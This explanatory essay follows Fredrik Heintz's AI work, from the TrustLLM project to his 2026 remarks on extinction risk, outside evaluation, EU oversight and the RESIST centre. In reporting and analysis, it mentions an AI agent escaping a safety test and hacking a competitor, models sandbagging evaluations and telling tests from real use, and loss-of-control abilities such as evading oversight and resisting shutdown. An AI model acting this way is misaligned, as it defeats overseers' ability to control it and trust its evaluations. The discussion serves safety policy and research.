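Good examples are scarce in small languages. Heintz's October slides describe a web application in which people rewrite an English prompt to sound natural and fit their own culture, and others rate the result. The aim was to collect 1,000 prompts in each of seven languages as raw material for the training examples. Heintz cited a 2023 study in which Zhou and colleagues improved a model's ability to follow instructions with only 1,000 high-quality examples. He also wanted a diverse group of people to write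 the examples.

The project worked on retrieval to reduce invented facts. In retrieval, software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Heintz distinguished fixed facts, such as who invented a technology, from facts that change, such as which club a footballer plays for. A model that relies only on its training will eventually get the changing facts wrong. Retrieval helps if the documents are correct and the model uses them properly.

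By April 2025 the researchers had trained a model with 7.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, on 2.3 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. It outperformed models such as Meta's Llama 2 7B, according to CORDIS's *Democratize Trustworthy and Efficient Large Language Model Technology for Europe*. Heintz's own slides suggest that this was a modest achievement. They contain results from ScandEval, a set of language tests, in which 1 is the best possible score and higher numbers are worse:

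| Model | English | Swedish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1.36 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.33 | 1.38 | 2.45 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.46 | 2.90 | 4.04 |

Llama 2 7B came last among the listed models in all seven languages Heintz showed. Llama 3 70B nearly matched GPT-4 in English but fell far behind in Icelandic, which shows why the TrustLLM project was needed. According to CORDIS, the project's official goal was to build the most powerful and trustworthy language models in Europe. The summary of results to April 2025 doesn't show whether it achieved its main aim, because it gives no figure for how often the new model makes things up.

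The tests may remain useful for longer than the model. The researchers developed EuroEval, a benchmarking platform covering seven tasks in eight languages, and made datasets for detecting bias in Danish and Dutch. They also studied the weaknesses of automatic testing. One paper listed by CORDIS is titled *Prompt Engineering Enhances Faroese MT, but Only Humans Can Tell* (MT is machine translation). If automatic scores can miss an improvement in a translation, they can presumably also miss subtler changes in a model's behaviour.

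TrustLLM addresses false information, bias, privacy, copyright, energy use and Europe's dependence on American companies. That dependence was also among the AI Commission's main security concerns. The project publishes its methods, so outside researchers can check them, which they cannot do with most commercial models. Openness would also be risky for a far more capable system, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

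The project's alignment work has little bearing on loss of control. A thousand well-written Faroese prompts can help a model give useful and culturally appropriate answers, but they cannot show whether a much more capable model would behave the same way when its inputs suggested it was not being monitored.

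## Heintz on extinction risk and outside evaluation, 2026

Heintz made his clearest known statement on extinction risk in September 2026 on *Aktuellt*, the evening news programme of the Swedish public broadcaster SVT. Söderlund (2026) covered the interview for the business news site Dagens PS in *Svensk professor om AI-risken* (Swedish professor on the AI risk). Heintz called the risk "low" but said it was impossible to "rule out". He thought the threat was less existential than others claimed. He was not afraid that AI would wipe out humanity, but he saw reason to worry about how unpredictable some models are.

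He also complained that there was "very little insight" into AI systems and a lack of outside observers to evaluate them. He said more third-party evaluation would increase transparency and understanding.

"Low" is slightly less dismissive than the "very low probability" in the AI Commission's roadmap, but one word from a television interview is weak evidence of a difference. Heintz is not known to have given a number or a time span. He does not seem to have been assuming slow progress, because in January he had told local radio that he expected an incredible amount to happen in AI, according to Linköping University's *News & Publications*.

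### The calls to slow down

Before the interview, an AI agent had escaped during a safety test and hacked into a competitor, an incident that directly affected OpenAI. A researcher had also resigned over the danger. Söderlund does not name him, but the description fits Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), Coxon wrote that the industry understood the potential risks but was moving ahead anyway.

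Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stricter regulation of his own industry and a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, according to NTB's *Professor med KI-advarsel* (Professor with AI warning). In 2023, by contrast, the labs had carried on despite the pause letter.

Others were suspicious or unconvinced. Donald Trump called the warnings a bluff, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saw no reason to slow down. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, thought the American companies wanted regulation to slow their competitors and keep their lead. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon had not explained what anyone should do about the danger.

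Norwegian experts supported the company leaders, according to Kræmer and Rønning (2026) in *KI-toppsjefar fryktar utviklinga* (AI chiefs fear the development). Olle Häggström had already gone further in a Swedish magazine article, which he published in English as *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026). He called AI the greatest single risk factor for the rest of the decade.

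Heintz has made no known statement for or against a slowdown. The closest is a remark from December 2026, when he became head of a new robotics institute. He said in Linköping University's *LiU leads cluster of excellence in robotics and AI* (2026) that AI was developing so fast, and the US and China were investing so heavily, that the EU and Sweden "can't afford to delay". He was talking about putting robots to work in places such as forests, mines and hospitals, and someone could want that to happen quickly while still wanting OpenAI to wait before training a more powerful model.

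### How much a low risk matters

Whether a low risk is acceptable depends on how low it is and what people get in return. In Häggström's taxi example, the people in the car face a 1% risk of death to save five minutes. If each has 40 years left to live, or about 21 million minutes, that risk amounts to an average loss of 210,000 minutes per person, which is almost five months. The five minutes saved would equal the average loss only if the chance of a fatal crash were about one in four million. People might call either one in a hundred or one in ten million a low risk, but only the second would be worth taking to save five minutes.

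With AI, the possible loss and gain are both much larger. In his 2025 paper, Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. At 1%, the figure would be 80 million.

If AI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, delaying it by a year would mean six million more deaths. But if the delay cut the probability of extinction from 1% to 0.9%, it would save eight million lives on average. Someone who agrees with Heintz that the risk is low could therefore still favour a slowdown. This reasoning depends on the delay lowering the risk, which it might not do if less careful developers used the time to catch up.

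Häggström discusses the "Faust parameter", computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because small risks add up. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release. Häggström does not name his own limit, but he judges the present risk to be in double-digit percentages, far above what he would accept.

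The best reply to all this is that nobody knows the probabilities. A person quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) said that people who offer a figure are "just giving you their gut feeling". Häggström concedes that the taxi example assumes a known probability, whereas no reliable estimates exist for new AI models. He also admits that decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Anyone who always did so could be talked into giving up almost anything to avoid a far-fetched disaster. A government that delayed new medicines because of an invented 1% risk would do real harm.

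This is a good reason to distrust exact figures, including Häggström's, but it also counts against "low", which is a judgement about probability too. Heintz himself had given a reason for caution nine months earlier in an interview with Linköping University (2025), saying it was "difficult to anticipate many of the risks in advance". He was talking about society's growing dependence on AI, but the difficulty is surely greater for systems that do not exist yet.

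Häggström proposes requiring developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He compares their position with that of the Manhattan Project physicists, who wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but their 1946 report, written a year after the first test, still called further work "highly desirable". Their conclusion closely resembles "low, but impossible to rule out". The physicists, however, could calculate how fast burning air would lose heat. There is no comparable theory for predicting what a very capable AI will do, so much of the evidence has to come from examining the systems themselves. Heintz's complaint about the lack of outside evaluators therefore matters more to the dispute than his estimate of the risk.

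### The International AI Safety Report

Heintz was a senior adviser to the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, according to his CV at Linköping University. The report surveys research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, leads the work, which began after an international summit on AI safety in 2023.

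The 2026 edition, published in February, concluded that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. According to a September summary by Axios, AI would first have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down.

Given this finding, someone could consistently call the risk low and still worry about unpredictable models. A model that behaves erratically can delete a company's files, but it cannot take over a country if it loses track of its plan after a day and its operators can switch it off. Nobody knows whether Heintz reasoned this way. The argument weakens as models improve. The agent that broke into a competitor showed one of the abilities on the list, gaining access to a system it was not supposed to reach. It did not need the others, and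 a single break-in is far less than a takeover, but a finding from February may be out of date by the end of the year.

According to a notice in the report's 2025 edition, the text does not represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. Heintz's role as an adviser shows that he knew the research on loss of control when he spoke on *Aktuellt*, but not which parts of it he found convincing.

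People who know this research well can disagree about how worried to be. In the same month that Heintz said he was not afraid, Bengio told the news agency AFP that there was a reason companies were saying "this is going too fast". He added that people like him had expected it for a long time.

### The EU's Scientific Panel

In 2026 Heintz also became one of 60 independent experts on the EU's Scientific Panel on AI. The panel advises the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

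The panel's strongest tool is a formal warning called a qualified alert. Its members can send one to the AI Office if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if they think it meets the law's criteria for "systemic risk", which bring stricter duties for its developer. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information it needs from a company.

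The Commission, not the panel, decides what happens next and has the powers to investigate and enforce. It can demand documents and access to the model, including its source code. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

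The panel's subject includes catastrophic risk. The preamble to the AI Act mentions models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Both are much closer to Häggström's and Bengio's worries than anything in the seven requirements that Heintz helped write in 2019.

But the experts need to know something about the model to suspect a concrete risk, and Heintz complained that outsiders know too little. The AI Act also mostly exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. An agent that escapes during a safety test, as in the incident before Heintz's interview, may do so before the panel has much chance to look at it.

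### What the companies offered

Within two months of the interview, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators more access. This was a step toward what Heintz had asked for, though nothing suggests that he influenced either company.

In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, which had measured how long a task AI can complete, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

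These agreements give evaluators much more insight. A tester who can use only the public version of a chatbot learns how it answers questions. An evaluator inside the company may also learn how the developers trained it, what went wrong in the process and whether staff follow their own safety rules. Transparency improves less, because the public learns only what the evaluators publish after any redactions.

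The evaluators also depend on the companies' consent. Anthropic likened the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, and the bank cannot choose them. Anthropic chose METR, which cannot stop it from releasing a model. The European Commission has powers more like those of a bank regulator, so the two approaches could complement each other. Evaluators inside a company might discover a problem early and, if they were free to report it, the Commission could act on it.

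Evaluation is less certain to settle how likely a catastrophe is. In his 2025 paper, Häggström argues that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter. Users kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. He also points out that a clever model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers would then have to trust the model in order to find out whether they could trust it, so he considers the procedure largely circular. The 2026 International AI Safety Report raised a related concern, that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use.

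Häggström's objection is strong against tests that rely only on a model's behaviour, but weaker against evaluators who can also study its internal workings and training records. Even so, a bad result is more informative than a good one. If evaluators catch a model copying itself to another server, they know it can do so, but if they don't, the model may be harmless or they may have tested the wrong thing. More evaluation could therefore more easily show that Heintz's "low" was too optimistic than prove him right.

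### RESIST

Heintz's research on AI security is now concentrated in RESIST (Resilience and Security for Trustworthy AI Systems). He became the centre's director in May 2026, and it held its launch in Stockholm on 1 October. The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research is paying SEK 60 million for work that runs until 2031. The researchers come from the universities of Linköping, Lund and Örebro and the research institute RISE.

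The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research wanted large AI systems to keep their main functions "even if an attacker has managed to penetrate" them, according to its *They get 60 million to protect AI systems against cyberattacks!*. This goes beyond ordinary computer security, which mostly tries to keep attackers out. Security researchers, who know how real attackers operate, have tended to work separately from AI researchers, who know more about how models fail.

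Linköping University's *RESIST* page describes four lines of work. The researchers want to verify that a model is trustworthy from its development to its retirement, and to protect it from attacks while it is running. They also want to ensure that software written with the help of AI is secure, and they are designing systems that keep working after losing a part, including groups of AI agents that work together. They plan to test the results on critical infrastructure, software services, and robots and vehicles, with support from companies such as Saab and Ericsson.

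A power company might use several AI agents to balance supply and demand. If an attacker fed one of them false readings that made it greatly underestimate a city's electricity needs, a resilient system would compare that agent's decisions with those of the other agents and with fixed physical limits. It would then cut off the agent whose decisions no longer made sense and keep the power on with the others, perhaps less efficiently, while engineers investigated.

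RESIST is most relevant to a catastrophe in which a hostile state or criminal group turns a country's AI systems against it. The AI Commission had worried about such attacks. RESIST's methods could also help against an AI that attacks other computers on its own initiative, like the agent that broke into a competitor, because a well-defended power grid is harder for either a person or a program to break into.

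The methods would help less if the dangerous AI were the system the engineers were trying to protect. Limits on what each agent may do would still reduce the damage, and verification might reveal a fault before anyone relied on the system. But a system built to keep working despite an intruder's interference must still let its rightful operators stop it. If it cannot reliably tell operators from intruders, its protection could prevent the operators from shutting it down. RESIST would also do little to stop someone from using a chatbot to design a biological weapon, because the AI may then be working exactly as its developer built it to.

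Heintz's new robotics institute will receive SEK 425 million over five years. Its goal is closer to the worry about unpredictability that he raised on *Aktuellt*. He said in December that robots are not yet reliable "because they don't know when they're wrong", and he wants to build ones that can detect when something is about to go wrong and recover. Such robots would be safer to work beside in a mine, but this ability, like Heintz's earlier drone monitor, would be little help against a system that competently pursued the wrong goal.
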